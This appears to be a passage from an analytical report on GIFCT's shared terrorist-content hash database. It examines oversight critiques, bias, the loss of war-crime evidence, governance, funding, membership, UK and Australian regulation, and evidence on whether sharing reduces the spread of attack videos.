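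Douek gave the best-known version of the criticism when she called such arrangements "content cartels", meaning platforms that work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. She acknowledged that, unlike ordinary cartels, which fix prices in secret, these companies advertise their cooperation and much of the public welcomes it. But she argued that cooperation adds to the existing lack of accountability in content moderation. Companies face less public pressure when they act together, but they don't have to explain themselves any better.

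She used the older system for images of child abuse to show how one wrong entry can spread. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps a list of such images, mistakenly added the cover of a Scorpions album. Internet providers that relied on the list blocked the band's Wikipedia article, which also stopped most British users from editing any page on Wikipedia. The charity made this mistake even though definitions of child abuse imagery are fairly settled, whereas some governments label dissidents as terrorists.

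Douek also expected the method to spread to new subjects. In the pattern she described, people identify a threat that companies can fight better together. When critics raise concerns about rights, supporters answer that the threat is serious and the scope narrow, but the scope later grows. By 2020, when she wrote, people had already proposed similar cooperation on foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes (AI-generated videos) and hate speech. Another article in Just Security described similar growth in GIFCT itself, which began with a shared database that may have been meant as a temporary solution and became a corporate-backed NGO.

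GIFCT's history fits this pattern, but it also shows why widening the scope is not always a sign of overreach. Critics of the UN list wanted the database to cover white supremacists, which required companies to rely less on the Security Council's decisions and more on their own. A narrow list is biased towards the enemies that states have agreed on, but a broad description of behaviour gives private moderators more discretion. No taxonomy can fully satisfy both the critics of that bias and the critics of that discretion.

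Douek wanted third-party oversight of the companies' cooperation, not an end to it. The same harmful material turns up on one platform after another, and she thought more competition between platforms would not solve that. She said such oversight was often part of the original plan for these schemes but had not happened.

Stanford CIS's *The Future of Free Speech Online May Depend on This Database* quotes Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, who said that politicians who demand initiatives like GIFCT appear to be making platforms act lawfully, but that in practice four companies had built an opaque and powerful system "applying rules that aren’t the law". GIFCT has become somewhat less opaque, since it now publishes its taxonomy and an annual report, but the taxonomy still rests on agreement among member companies, not on legislation. Platforms may remove material that is legal to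 post, but Keller's point is that a government that encourages this gets speech restricted without having to pass a law or defend one in court.

Governments cannot add hashes themselves, because only member companies have access to the database. This partly addresses the fear some executives expressed in 2016 that states would ask to have their own images included. But a government can still report a video to a platform. If the platform removes the video and finds that it fits the taxonomy, it can share the hash.

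### Bias, and evidence of war crimes

GIFCT commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, to assess its effects on human rights, and published the assessment in July 2021. According to GIFCT's summary, BSR found that many of the people it consulted thought the database's narrow scope reflected wider discrimination in counterterrorism, a field they thought paid disproportionate attention to Islamist content compared with white supremacist content. BSR saw the review of the taxonomy as an opportunity to "proactively address bias", and recommended that GIFCT work towards a common understanding of terrorism and violent extremism.

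This objection had more effect than most. GIFCT wrote that BSR's recommendations had informed every part of its taxonomy review, and it changed the rules that had produced the imbalance. But BSR was not entirely independent of GIFCT, which had hired it to do the assessment, chosen what the assessment would cover, and later worked with it to help applicants meet the human rights conditions for membership. These ties do not make BSR's findings wrong, and the findings were critical of GIFCT.

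Muslims who post news, prayers or political opinions in Arabic are more likely to share images that resemble jihadist propaganda than people who write about other subjects. If most of the hashes still come from that propaganda because of the taxonomy's earlier focus, most of the mistaken matches will probably affect people like them. Expanding the taxonomy to include far-right manifestos makes the database more balanced but does not reduce those mistakes.

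For groups that document war crimes, even a correct match can be harmful. The Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war in Syria, has long objected that platforms delete videos that could serve as evidence. Such videos can fall under the definition of graphic violence, which covers the murder, torture and execution of defenceless people, including the exploitation of prisoners. Those acts are war crimes when they take place in an armed conflict. The perpetrators often film them, and the International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli relied partly on videos of killings that had appeared on social media.

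Suppose an armed group films an execution and posts the video as propaganda. A platform removes it and shares the hash. An activist who saved a copy then uploads it to a second platform, with the date and the name of the village, so that investigators can find it. The second platform's software matches the copy to the hash. Whether the copy stays up depends on whether the company reviews the match and makes an exception for documentation, and on whether the moderator understands the caption. If the company blocks the upload automatically, investigators may never learn that the video exists.

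GIFCT's replies don't help much here. Members do decide separately, so one of them could keep the video or store a copy for a court. A company can also withdraw a hash, but it would have no obvious reason to, because the video fit the taxonomy, and withdrawing the hash would not restore files that other platforms had already deleted. It is hard to say how much evidence investigators have lost because of the shared database, since each platform also removes such videos with its own tools.

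### Can an outsider look at what was hashed?

GIFCT does not store the images and videos behind the hashes, so nobody outside the member companies can inspect them through GIFCT. An independent researcher with access to the whole database would see only hashes and labels, and would have to ask the companies for the originals.

Sometimes the companies could not supply the original files, because they had deleted them to comply with privacy law. If a member then leaves the hash in the database, nobody can check its label against the source file. Another member can judge the hash only when one of its own users uploads something that matches.

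There are good reasons not to publish the hashes or store the original material in one place. If the hashes were public, a propagandist could keep editing a video until it no longer matched any of them. A large central collection of terrorist videos would create the legal and security problems that hashes were meant to avoid. Neither risk is a reason to deny access to a few trusted auditors.

Such an audit could be small. An auditor could draw 1,000 of the 408,000 distinct items at random and ask the contributing companies to show the originals. If 20 did not fit the taxonomy, the estimated error rate would be 2 percent, and the true rate would very probably be between about 1 and 3 percent. The auditor would also learn how many originals the companies no longer had. A human rights archive could submit hashes of its own videos and ask which matched, without seeing anything else in the database.

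Members check one another by leaving feedback on hashes, and the contributor may withdraw a hash in response. At the end of 2024, about 2 percent of hashes (roughly 46,000) had feedback, and the vast majority of it was agreement. This is mildly reassuring, but it provides little evidence about the other 98 percent because members chose which hashes to comment on. Only GIFCT and participating members can see the comments. GIFCT has acknowledged that too few companies take part and says it is trying to find out why.

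Users have fewer ways to challenge a removal. GIFCT requires its members to be able to handle appeals, but someone whose video is removed from five services may have to appeal to each one. A company that accepts the appeal can restore the video and record its disagreement with the hash, but only the contributor can stop further matches elsewhere, by withdrawing the hash.

Just Security's article on the Christchurch removals complained that the public knew nothing about the database's error rates or how companies acted on matches, and almost nothing about appeals. GIFCT's reports now give the number of hashes, the share with each label and the reasons for withdrawing hashes. But the figures on the database describe its contents rather than its accuracy, so the complaint about error rates still applies.

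In 2024 GIFCT invited outsiders to review the database. Researchers from START, a US centre for the study of terrorism, led a working group with company representatives and experts from six government and civil society organisations. The group reported on how members used the database and how well the database and the taxonomy worked. GIFCT described this as a way of gathering feedback, which is useful for improving the rules but is not an independent check of the entries.

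### The advisory committee and the new council

The Independent Advisory Committee has been the main formal way for outsiders to advise GIFCT since it became a separate organisation. Under GIFCT's *Interim Terms of Reference* (2021), the committee's purpose was to provide guidance and assess progress. GIFCT's *Terms of Reference* (2026) put more emphasis on guiding the Operating Board, partly through an annual report on GIFCT's priorities and past performance. When GIFCT was looking for new committee members in October 2025, its *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025) described the committee as a strategic adviser to the board.

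Most of the committee came from civil society, which GIFCT defines broadly enough to include researchers, foundations and technical experts. In 2026 GIFCT's *Governance* listed ten civil society members, six governments, the EU and a UN counter-terrorism body. The governments had to belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promise to support human rights online. This rule kept out many of the governments most likely to call their opponents terrorists.

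The committee met alongside the board, so its members could raise concerns directly with the companies. But the board, on which Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats, also reviewed and updated the committee's membership, so the companies could influence who advised them. The companies were also free to reject the advice, and committee members had no access to the database. Some members had also helped shape the rules by co-writing one of the papers for the 2021 taxonomy report.

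In a 2022 article, New_ Public raised a similar doubt about GIFCT as a whole, questioning whether it had the power or the incentive to challenge the companies that funded and governed it. GIFCT has some influence over applicants because it can refuse to admit a company that does not meet its conditions, but it has less over the large companies it depends on.

The committee's own leaders have been more positive, though with some criticisms. Ghayda Hassan, the outgoing chair, wrote in a letter in GIFCT's report for 2024 that the committee and the board had become mature and constructive bodies with real influence on policy. She was also troubled that governments, civil society and the technology industry were failing to take bold decisions together. She hoped GIFCT would recruit beyond the subsidiaries of existing members and find ways to engage riskier platforms that are less interested in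 regulation. In October 2025, GIFCT named her vice-chair, Jonathan Russell, as the next chair.

On 18 November 2026 GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council. GIFCT's account of its annual member forum, published the next day, described the change as a move towards a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". More expertise could improve the taxonomy, particularly for material that moderators find hard to classify. Flexibility is a less certain benefit, because a board can more easily ignore advisers it consults when it chooses than a standing committee that reports every year. Since Douek's objection was about oversight, the council can answer it only if people outside the member companies can examine hashed material and get mistakes corrected.

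## What does taking part cost, who pays, and who stayed out?

The companies on GIFCT's Operating Board provide its budget, and until 2025 other members could use its tools for free. Members contribute mostly work rather than money, and that work can be harder for small platforms than for large ones.

### What a member has to do

GIFCT is open to any digital service that meets six conditions. According to GIFCT's report for 2025, a member must:

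1. ban terrorism or violent extremism explicitly in a public policy
2. let users report content and appeal against decisions, and act on both
3. use automated moderation tools, or show interest in the hash-sharing database or similar tools
4. publish regular figures on how much content it removes
5. commit publicly to the UN's human rights principles for business, and explain how they apply to its moderation
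6. work with civil society organisations against extremism, for example by consulting them on its rules

Large platforms have usually done most of this already for other reasons, but a small platform may have to start from nothing. Four platforms published their first transparency report in 2024 while preparing to join, and three more companies working with GIFCT published their first in 2025.

GIFCT's staff help applicants for free and review their human rights commitments. GIFCT, its members and the Operating Board then confirm the new member, so a company may need its competitors' agreement to join.

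To use the hash-sharing database, a member must also sign the information-sharing agreement and follow a code of conduct. Its engineers must connect its upload system to the database, and its managers must decide what to do after a match. Membership requires none of this, since the third condition is only that a company be interested, so the number of members is a poor guide to how many companies match hashes. At the end of 2025, GIFCT listed 23 services and companies that had connected or were connecting. The list was the same as a year earlier, except that X, formerly Twitter, was no longer on it. It included none of the seven companies that joined in 2025, among them TikTok and Snap, which both carry huge amounts of video.

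Human review adds a continuing cost. In the earlier example, a platform with 100 million uploads a day had 1,500 matches to check. At one minute each, that would take 25 hours a day, or the work of four or five full-time moderators. A company with that many uploads could easily afford them.

### What GIFCT spends, and who pays

The figures in the table come from GIFCT's reports for 2024 and 2025.

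| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributions received** | **$3,207,500** | **$3,760,921** |
| Member support | $1,117,713 | $1,226,367 |
| Administration and operations | $967,692 | $879,937 |
| Academic research network | $489,000 | $391,669 |
| Events and outside engagement | $366,538 | $347,193 |
| Incident response and hash-sharing database | $183,753 | $215,588 |
| Working groups | $119,960 | $115,642 |
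| Fundraising and development | $61,074 | $62,827 |
| **Total spending** | **$3,305,731** | **$3,239,223** |

The database and incident response, GIFCT's best-known work, accounted for less than 7 percent of its spending in 2025. The share can be this small because members' own engineers and moderators do most of that work, and their wages do not appear in GIFCT's accounts.

At first the four founders paid for everything. At the end of 2021, GIFCT began suggesting donations to other members, based on their revenue. GIFCT's report for 2024 lists a leadership level above $750,000 and voluntary contributions below it, but not what each founder paid. If Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, the three companies then on the board, each paid at the leadership level, they provided at least $2.25 million, or 70 percent of GIFCT's income. Given that income, at most four companies could have paid at that level.

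GIFCT made membership dues compulsory in 2025, saying it wanted to make its finances more sustainable and equitable. Its income rose by 17 percent that year, and it went from a shortfall of about $98,000 to a surplus of about $520,000. The dues may not explain the whole increase, because the 2025 total also includes money from non-members. GIFCT mentions a grant that year from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, for a report on AI.

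### Is this a costly practice?

The financial cost is trivial for the largest members. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, so in about 11 minutes it took in enough to cover GIFCT's entire spending for the year.

Taking part is a bigger burden for smaller companies. If the 39 members at the end of 2025 had split that year's spending equally, each would have paid about $83,000, more than some small sites could afford. A small site may also employ only a few engineers, and connecting it to the database could take one of them three months.

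Having moderators watch every livestream would cost far more. Facebook said in 2019 that it carried millions of live broadcasts a day. If a platform carried two million a day, each lasting 15 minutes, it would have 500,000 hours of video to watch. If each moderator could watch ten streams at once for eight hours, the platform would need 6,250 moderators on duty every day and about 8,750 on staff to cover days off. At $40,000 each, they would cost $350 million a year, which is more than 100 times GIFCT's budget but only about 0.2 percent of Meta's revenue.

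Delaying livestreams would cost less in wages but would damage the product. Streamers on Twitch talk with their audience as they play. A delay long enough to have hidden the Buffalo killings would make that very hard, because each reply would take more than two minutes to arrive. A platform that limited who may broadcast would also lose users, because new streamers could go to a competitor with looser rules.

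GIFCT's membership conditions don't include limits on livestreaming. Some platforms have set limits on their own, as YouTube did with its subscriber minimum for streaming from a phone. Most of the practices that the companies adopted jointly cost large platforms little and leave their products unchanged.

### Why some large services joined late

GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024. Seven companies joined in 2025: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and a small platform called 4D Hype. X left that year, so GIFCT ended 2025 with 39 members. It had 44 by November 2026.

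TikTok's late arrival is the most surprising, because it was already one of the world's largest video services and copies of the Buffalo video had appeared on it in 2022. It took part in one of GIFCT's working groups in 2024, so it was not hostile to the organization. In the annual report for 2025, TikTok said it had joined for expert advice, shared intelligence and support for its teams, but neither company explained there why it had not joined earlier. TikTok could have afforded to meet the conditions years before. Its competitors' say over admissions may also have been an obstacle, but nothing in the two companies' statements shows that anyone used it to keep TikTok out.

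Snap's case is different because it had joined the founders' shared database by December 2017. Oath, later renamed Yahoo, had also joined by then, and it became a GIFCT member in 2024. Both had evidently used the database without being members of the later organisation.

Regulation may have encouraged some of the newcomers to join. GIFCT advertises membership as a way to gain credibility with policymakers, and Britain's first rules on illegal content under its Online Safety Act came into force in March 2025, the year a record number of companies joined. GIFCT had also begun to pay more attention to gaming and had a working group on it in 2024, which may have made membership more useful to Roblox. The evidence for both explanations is mainly that the timing fits.

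Several services that had hosted copies of attack videos still appeared not to use the database. Telegram, Reddit, Rumble and BitChute were not on GIFCT's list of users at the end of 2025, nor among the 13 companies that had joined GIFCT in the previous two years. The membership conditions may put off the platforms GIFCT most needs, because a site that attracts users by removing very little has no obvious reason to ban extremism explicitly, publish removal figures and pay dues.

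### How X left and the board changed

At first the Operating Board consisted of the four founding companies, including Twitter. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X the following year.

In August 2024, Alchemiq's *Tech online anti-terror group issues concern over Hamas content* reported that GIFCT was concerned about Hamas material on X. BusinessWorld's *Tech industry group concerned over extremist content on X* described turmoil within GIFCT over X's place on the board. Citing *The Sunday Times*, it reported that researchers at the Community Security Trust, a British charity that works against antisemitism, had found propaganda from Hamas, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad within ten minutes of searching on X. The charity considered X the easiest platform for finding such videos.

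That is a serious criticism of a company that was helping to run a counterterrorism organisation, but a quick search shows only that videos were easy to find, not how many there were or how quickly X removed them. Platforms also have more room to disagree about Hamas and Hezbollah than about ISIS, because neither group is on the UN sanctions list that GIFCT's founders used as common ground.

X left GIFCT in stages. GIFCT's 2024 report, published in 2025, lists only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as board members. But X took part in a working group in 2024, and GIFCT still listed it as a user of the database at the end of that year. X ended its membership in 2025. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its own trust and safety work, without mentioning the dispute over the board. Dues also became compulsory that year, but there is no direct evidence that either the dispute or the dues led X to leave.

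GIFCT's human rights assessment had recommended opening the board to companies other than the founders, and in 2024 the board changed its rules to let members elect up to two more companies for one-year terms. In late 2025 the members elected Discord and Twitch for 2026. Both had direct experience of the problem from the Buffalo attack.

The chair rotates among the remaining founders, with Microsoft in 2024, YouTube in 2025 and Meta in 2026. In its account of the November 2026 member forum, GIFCT wrote that it was opening another elected seat and that voting was still under way. The new seat would bring the number of elected companies to three, equal to the number of founders, so the founders would lose their majority if each company has one vote. They would still have considerable influence as long as GIFCT depended on their money.

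### Free riding

Free riding means benefiting from a joint effort without bearing a fair part of its cost. Suppose a platform finds and removes a new propaganda video. Checking the video against GIFCT's taxonomy and labelling its hash takes another $10 of staff time, and the hash saves 20 other platforms $2 each. Sharing saves $40 for $10 of work, but the platform that does the work gets none of the savings because it has already removed the video. It would do best to keep its hashes to itself and use everyone else's, but if every platform did that, the database would be empty.

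Companies still contribute to the database, partly because sharing usually takes little extra work. They already hash the videos they remove so that they can block new copies on their own services. A large company may also gain enough from fewer copies in circulation, or from a better reputation with governments, to pay for GIFCT even if others do not. This helps explain why the founders were willing to fund it alone.

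GIFCT members can still free ride in several ways. A member can match uploads against the database without adding hashes, and GIFCT's reports for 2024 and 2025 do not show how many each company contributed. Members also seldom give feedback on one another's hashes, although this feedback helps everyone decide how far to trust a label. Until GIFCT introduced compulsory dues, members could leave the founders to pay the bills. GIFCT can now create hashes itself, so part of the work no longer depends on members volunteering.

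Companies outside GIFCT cannot use the database, but they still get some of the benefits. If Facebook and YouTube stop most copies of a video, fewer people will have one to post on X. Any company can also use the matching software that Facebook published. Excluding non-payers from the database does not take away these benefits, and it can backfire, because a video may spread from a site without the hashes back to other platforms. GIFCT therefore has to charge enough to share the cost fairly without driving away small platforms.

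### How British law changes the incentives

Laws can require companies to do some of this work whether or not they join, as the EU's one-hour removal rule already does. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom writes codes of practice that describe how services can meet their duties to protect users from illegal content.

The UK government explains in a memorandum on the crisis measures that a company may depart from the codes if it can show that another method works equally well. But a company that follows all the relevant measures counts as having complied, which gives it a good reason to follow them.

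In June 2025 Ofcom consulted on a package of additional safety measures, then brought forward those on crises because online harms can escalate quickly. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published on 9 June, largely confirmed its proposals. Under the protocol, covered services should have a written crisis plan, activate it as soon as reasonably practicable and afterwards review how it worked. Ofcom defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation with a serious threat to public safety in the UK, linked to a significant increase in illegal content or content harmful to children. An attack abroad can count only if it creates such a threat in the UK.

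In November, Ofcom set out new requirements for "relevant services" to find and remove known terrorist content through hash matching, according to *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material*, by the British radio station LBC. Most of the announcement concerned child sexual abuse. *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, by the Society for Computers & Law, added that the package needed parliamentary approval and that Ofcom was considering directing some services to use particular technologies.

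| Measure | Services affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Written crisis plan and later review | Large services at medium risk, and services of any size at high risk, of harms such as terrorism and hate | Confirmed by Ofcom in June 2026, subject to the parliamentary process |
| Direct crisis channel for police | Large services at medium or high risk | Confirmed at the same time, on the same terms |
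| Hash matching for known terrorist content | "Relevant services" | Announced in November 2026, expected from early 2027 |
| Human moderators for livestreams | Platforms with livestreaming | Dropped |

The measure in the last row would have cost platforms the most. Ofcom dropped it and was uncertain whether human moderators would be effective, according to LBC's *Ofcom scraps plans to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams*. It also dropped a plan to restrict some features when children broadcast, because the government was preparing its own limits on livestreaming for under-18s. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, called the decisions astonishing. Ofcom did keep a requirement that users be able to report imminent physical harm during a stream.

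Ofcom also has a stronger power over individual companies. It can issue a Technology Notice, an order to deal with terrorist or child abuse content, when it considers this necessary and proportionate (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom published its final guidance in May 2026, but it cannot use the power until the government has approved minimum standards of accuracy and technologies that meet them have been accredited. Such standards could provide the outside check on accuracy that GIFCT's database lacks.

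The hash-matching rules would remove one advantage of staying outside GIFCT, because services could no longer save money by not matching uploads. GIFCT's database is an obvious source of the hashes they would need. X also remains answerable to the regulator, Ofcom, which announced in October 2026 that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026).

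But a duty to match hashes doesn't require companies to share them, so a company could comply by using others' hashes and contributing none of its own. The crisis plans have a similar limit, since each is internal to one company and the new channel connects that company with the police, not its competitors. GIFCT could address the first problem by requiring members that use the database to add or review hashes in proportion to their size.

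## Does the sharing reduce the spread of attack videos?

Hash matching clearly works within a single company. Of the copies Facebook found after Christchurch, it blocked about four in five before any user saw them. The benefit a company gets from its rivals' hashes is much harder to determine. The shared database has been running since 2017, but neither GIFCT nor any member appears to have published a count of the copies that sharing has stopped.

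When people say the arrangement works, they may mean that there are fewer copies of attack videos on members' platforms, fewer copies across the internet, or fewer attacks. The first doesn't guarantee the other two, because a video removed from YouTube can reappear on Telegram, and someone planning an attack can learn from a single copy.

### What would have to be measured

To measure what sharing achieved, a company would need to count the copies it removed because of another member's hash, record how quickly it removed them, and estimate how many people this kept from seeing the video. Working out what would have happened without the shared hash is the hard part.

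Suppose a video site removes 1,000 copies of an attack video in a day. It finds 600 with its own hashes, 100 through user reports, and 300 with hashes from other GIFCT members. If its own software would have found 200 of those 300 an hour later, sharing sped up 200 removals and added only 100. If each of the 200 would have gained 20 views in that hour, and each of the 100 would have gained 300 views before the site found it some other way, sharing prevented 34,000 views. The company could truthfully announce that it removed 300 copies thanks to GIFCT, but it would have found most of them anyway.

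A company could collect most of this information without leaving any video online for longer. When an upload matched a shared hash, the company's system could record who contributed the hash and whether its own tools also recognised the file. Estimating the views would take more guesswork, because a few copies of a video often get most of the audience.

### What GIFCT and its members publish

GIFCT mainly publishes figures about its own activity. For example, its *Our Impact in 2024* highlights seven activations of the Incident Response Framework and 408,000 distinct items in the database. Neither figure measures video removals. Growth in the database is also hard to interpret. The number of distinct items rose by 38,000 in 2024, while the total number of hashes fell slightly because members deleted some they no longer needed.

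GIFCT's report for that year also quotes Twitch, which said that information shared during incidents had helped it act faster, but not how much faster. In 2023, a GIFCT working group considered what organisations should tell the public after an attack. The indicators it proposed in a handbook included the audience for announcements and how often to make them (GIFCT, 2023), and concerned how organisations communicate rather than what their response achieved. Another part of the handbook covered how to assess whether content had gone viral, but GIFCT's account of hash sharing in 2024 contains no figures on removals, speed or viewers.

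Regulation has made companies publish more, though not these figures. X reported receiving 15 removal orders under the EU's terrorist content rules in 2025 and complying with all of them. Users in the EU made 4,351 complaints about how X enforced its policy on violent and hateful entities, and X granted 450. X also said it labels hashes of rule-breaking content to stop people reposting it, but did not say how many uploads this caught or whether any hashes came from other companies.

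Members' feedback on hashes is the closest thing to public evidence that companies use each other's hashes. About 2 percent of hashes, or roughly 46,000, had feedback at the end of 2024. A company usually has reason to comment on a hash only when it finds a matching file, so tens of thousands of shared hashes have probably matched something on a second service. This is little help in estimating the number of removals, since one hash might match a single upload or a million. Many of the hashes without feedback may also have matched files.

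### What the 2024 review looked at

The working group led by START, a US research consortium, came closest to an outside evaluation of the database. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* describes a plan for about five meetings between April and October 2024, along with consultations with member companies and feedback sessions with international experts. The group was to review the rules for what members may add to the database, look for gaps and suggest ways to expand the rules.

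VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* summarises START's report with an emphasis on transparency and accuracy. A review based on meetings can show why companies don't use a tool, but counting the copies the tool stops would require the companies' removal records. GIFCT's description of the review mentions no such records.

The group identified barriers that kept members from giving feedback and using other functions of the database. GIFCT's annual report does not name those barriers, but it says that members use the database differently depending on their rules, how their platforms operate, and their technical resources and staff. A small company might connect to the database but have nobody available to comment on other companies' hashes.

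GIFCT (2025) promised to implement START's recommendations that year. Ghayda Hassan, who chaired its advisory committee, wrote that the database work involved clarifying parts of the inclusion criteria and giving members new ways to collaborate. More than seven years after the database began operating, GIFCT also said it was still identifying effective metrics for progress on feedback and collaboration. Such metrics would help GIFCT manage the database, but more feedback would not by itself show that fewer people had seen attack videos.

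### What companies told Australia's regulator

The best independent evidence on how companies use hash matching comes from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. In March 2024 it sent legally enforceable notices to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit, Telegram and X, asking what they had done about terrorist and violent extremist material between April 2023 and February 2024. It published the main results a year later in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025).

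The table covers the services for which eSafety's findings are most relevant to the shared database.

| Service | Did it check for known terrorist images and videos? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes, with hashes from GIFCT | It used only exact hashes |
| Google Drive, consumer version | Yes, when users shared files | It did not check files in storage |
| Gemini, Google's AI service | Not in images that users uploaded with prompts | Google checked these images only for known child abuse material |
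| Messenger and Instagram Direct | Yes | Meta did not check end-to-end encrypted messages |
| WhatsApp Channels | No | WhatsApp had matching in place by May 2024, almost a year after launch |
| Telegram private groups and channels | Yes | Telegram used only hashes of material it had removed itself |
| Telegram Chats | No | Telegram cited users' privacy |

These answers show that a company can belong to GIFCT, and even have access to its hashes, without using the hashes everywhere it could. Google had the hashes and the matching technology but did not apply them to images that people uploaded to Gemini. It also did not take web addresses from GIFCT.

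YouTube's reliance on exact hashes was a more serious limit, because a shared hash would match only an identical copy of the file another member had hashed.

In May 2025 Google told the regulator that YouTube had also used machine-learning classifiers to find altered copies and new material, and that Drive had used a proprietary tool to find partial matches of shared videos. eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) therefore limited the criticism about exact matches to YouTube. The classifiers may have caught many of the copies that exact hashes missed. However, if YouTube's own classifier finds an edited copy, another company's hash may not have helped at all.

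Telegram told eSafety that it did not use hashes from outside sources. After seeing a draft of the findings, it added that it routinely reviewed databases compiled by Europol. The regulator pointed out that Telegram could miss material that other companies had already found and hashed.

eSafety also collected figures on how long companies took to deal with user reports, which give a rough idea of what a match at upload can save. In Australia, half of the reports that Meta confirmed as terrorist or violent extremist content took longer than 4.2 hours on Facebook's news feed, 15.5 hours on Instagram's feed and 59.5 hours on Threads. If Threads blocks a copy at upload because of a shared hash, nobody sees it there. If it relies on a user report instead, the copy may stay up for days. Companies probably work faster after a major attack, so these figures may overstate the savings when a new video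 is spreading most quickly.

All of this evidence comes from the companies' own descriptions, and eSafety asked mainly about their tools, not about what shared hashes achieved. Google's later additions show that even a compulsory answer can leave out important information. The period covered ended in February 2024, so some of the gaps may have closed since.

Two important companies provided less information. X challenged its notice before a tribunal, and the published findings contain no answers from it. Telegram replied five months late. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, the regulator issued Telegram a penalty of 957,780 Australian dollars, which it did not pay. In April 2025 Telegram went to court, arguing that it was not the provider of the service and did not have to respond. It dropped the case that November.

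Sharing has probably reduced the number of copies of attack videos on members' platforms. The technology works, at least one very large company confirmed that it used GIFCT's hashes, and members have evidently found matches for some of them. But the reduction could be anywhere from small to substantial, depending on how much each company would have caught with its own tools.

### Why comparing attacks can mislead

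Twitch ended the stream of the Buffalo attack less than two minutes after the violence began, whereas Facebook probably left the original Christchurch video up for at least half an hour. GIFCT introduced its crisis protocol between the two attacks, but it activated the protocol about two hours after the Buffalo attack, so the activation cannot explain why Twitch cut the stream so quickly. At most, lessons that Twitch had learned through GIFCT from earlier attacks helped it prepare.

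The attacks also differed. The Christchurch gunman advertised his broadcast on 8chan, and his video reached a huge general audience through news coverage. The Memphis gunman attracted much less interest. If his video spread less, that may be because fewer people wanted to share it.

Companies adopted the protocol in response to an exceptionally bad case, which further distorts the comparison. Most attack videos would spread less than the Christchurch video even if companies changed nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. Similarly, someone who starts taking a vitamin after the worst cold of their life will probably have a milder cold next time, whether or not the vitamin works.

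Each company's own defences also changed, sometimes for the worse. Facebook and YouTube developed better detection after 2019, which would have reduced the number of copies even without sharing. But between March and December 2023, Meta cut its trust and safety staff, not counting engineers and content moderators, by 27.8 percent, and the number of moderators it employed through contractors fell by 10.6 percent. Over roughly the same period, Google cut its comparable safety staff by 10.7 percent but increased its moderators by 7.9 percent.

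The services where people might find a video also changed. WhatsApp launched Channels in 2023, and Meta began making Messenger end-to-end encrypted by default, which put many messages out of reach of server-side matching (eSafety's *Summary of industry responses to mandatory transparency notices* (2025)). TikTok grew into one of the largest video services while outside GIFCT. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview with GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, the interviewer said that GIFCT had not approved an earlier application from TikTok. Fink did not dispute or explain this. If GIFCT did turn TikTok away, its own decision caused part of the gap in the system.

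A better study would track copies of an old video instead of comparing new attacks. The Christchurch footage still circulates, so researchers could count copies on two similar services every month, before and after one of them connects to the database. If copies fell by 60 percent on the connected service and by 20 percent on the other, the connection might account for about 40 percentage points of the fall. This assumes the two services would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers could partly check by comparing the months before the connection. No such study seems to have been published.

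### Are there fewer copies across the internet?

The Christchurch video still circulates online. In 2025, the Australian regulator eSafety said recordings of it were still among the terrorist and violent extremist material that Australians reported most often. Its *Terrorist and extremist material on social media* adds that people were resharing attackers' footage, including from Christchurch, on mainstream platforms. The regulator didn't say how many copies it had found. Frequent reports may partly reflect how well people recognise the video, but they show that ordinary users still come across it.

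Surviving copies are hard to search for systematically. A researcher would have to look in private groups and on small file-sharing sites as well as searching the large platforms, and possessing the video is a crime in New Zealand. After the Buffalo attack, Tech Against Terrorism found copies of that attack's video on at least 26 platforms, but its count doesn't show how many copies there were in total or how many there would have been without GIFCT.

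In a report on file-sharing services, GIFCT and Britain's Home Office found a similar problem. Terrorist and violent extremist material remained available on these services despite bans, hash matching and systems for reporting it. Links to the files from other platforms were especially hard to deal with. Hash matching may still have reduced the amount of material, since some copies could remain even after a large fall in their number.

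Removing material may also push the people who share it to other services. Fink said that terrorist and violent extremist groups had adapted to the large companies' early measures and moved to different kinds of platforms. *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes a move to peer-to-peer and blockchain-based networks, where no single company can delete a file. Some ISIS supporters have experimented with recording propaganda permanently on public blockchains. Both accounts make this plausible, but neither measures how much of the material moves or separates the effect of shared hashes from that of each company's own enforcement.

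Even if many copies move to small services, fewer people could end up watching. Suppose the large platforms remove 1,000 copies that would have received 500 views each, and supporters respond by posting 2,000 copies on small sites, where each gets 50 views. The number of copies has doubled, but views have fallen from 500,000 to 100,000. The remaining audience may contain more committed extremists, who know where to look, and fewer people who come across the video by accident.

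Membership of GIFCT is also a poor guide to where the material is most common. Capital Brief's *Tech giants to report on how they tackle terrorism to eSafety Commissioner* cited an OECD ranking of mainstream platforms that put Telegram first for terrorist and violent extremist material, followed by YouTube, X, Facebook and Instagram. Telegram was outside GIFCT, but the other four were using GIFCT's database or connecting to it. Very large services tend to have more of most kinds of content, and extremists have good reason to post where the audience is, so the ranking does not mean that the database failed.

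The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion about the internet as a whole than about members' platforms. Sharing may well have reduced the total audience for attack videos, because members include some of the world's largest services. It is not known whether sharing has reduced the total number of copies.

### Does it prevent violence?

No published study appears to show that GIFCT's database or crisis protocol has prevented an attack. But they might prevent some, because an attacker who expects platforms to remove his video quickly may see less point in filming a killing, and because fewer people may find footage that inspires them to copy it. The Buffalo attacker cared about his audience, since he compared streaming services partly by how easily people could watch.

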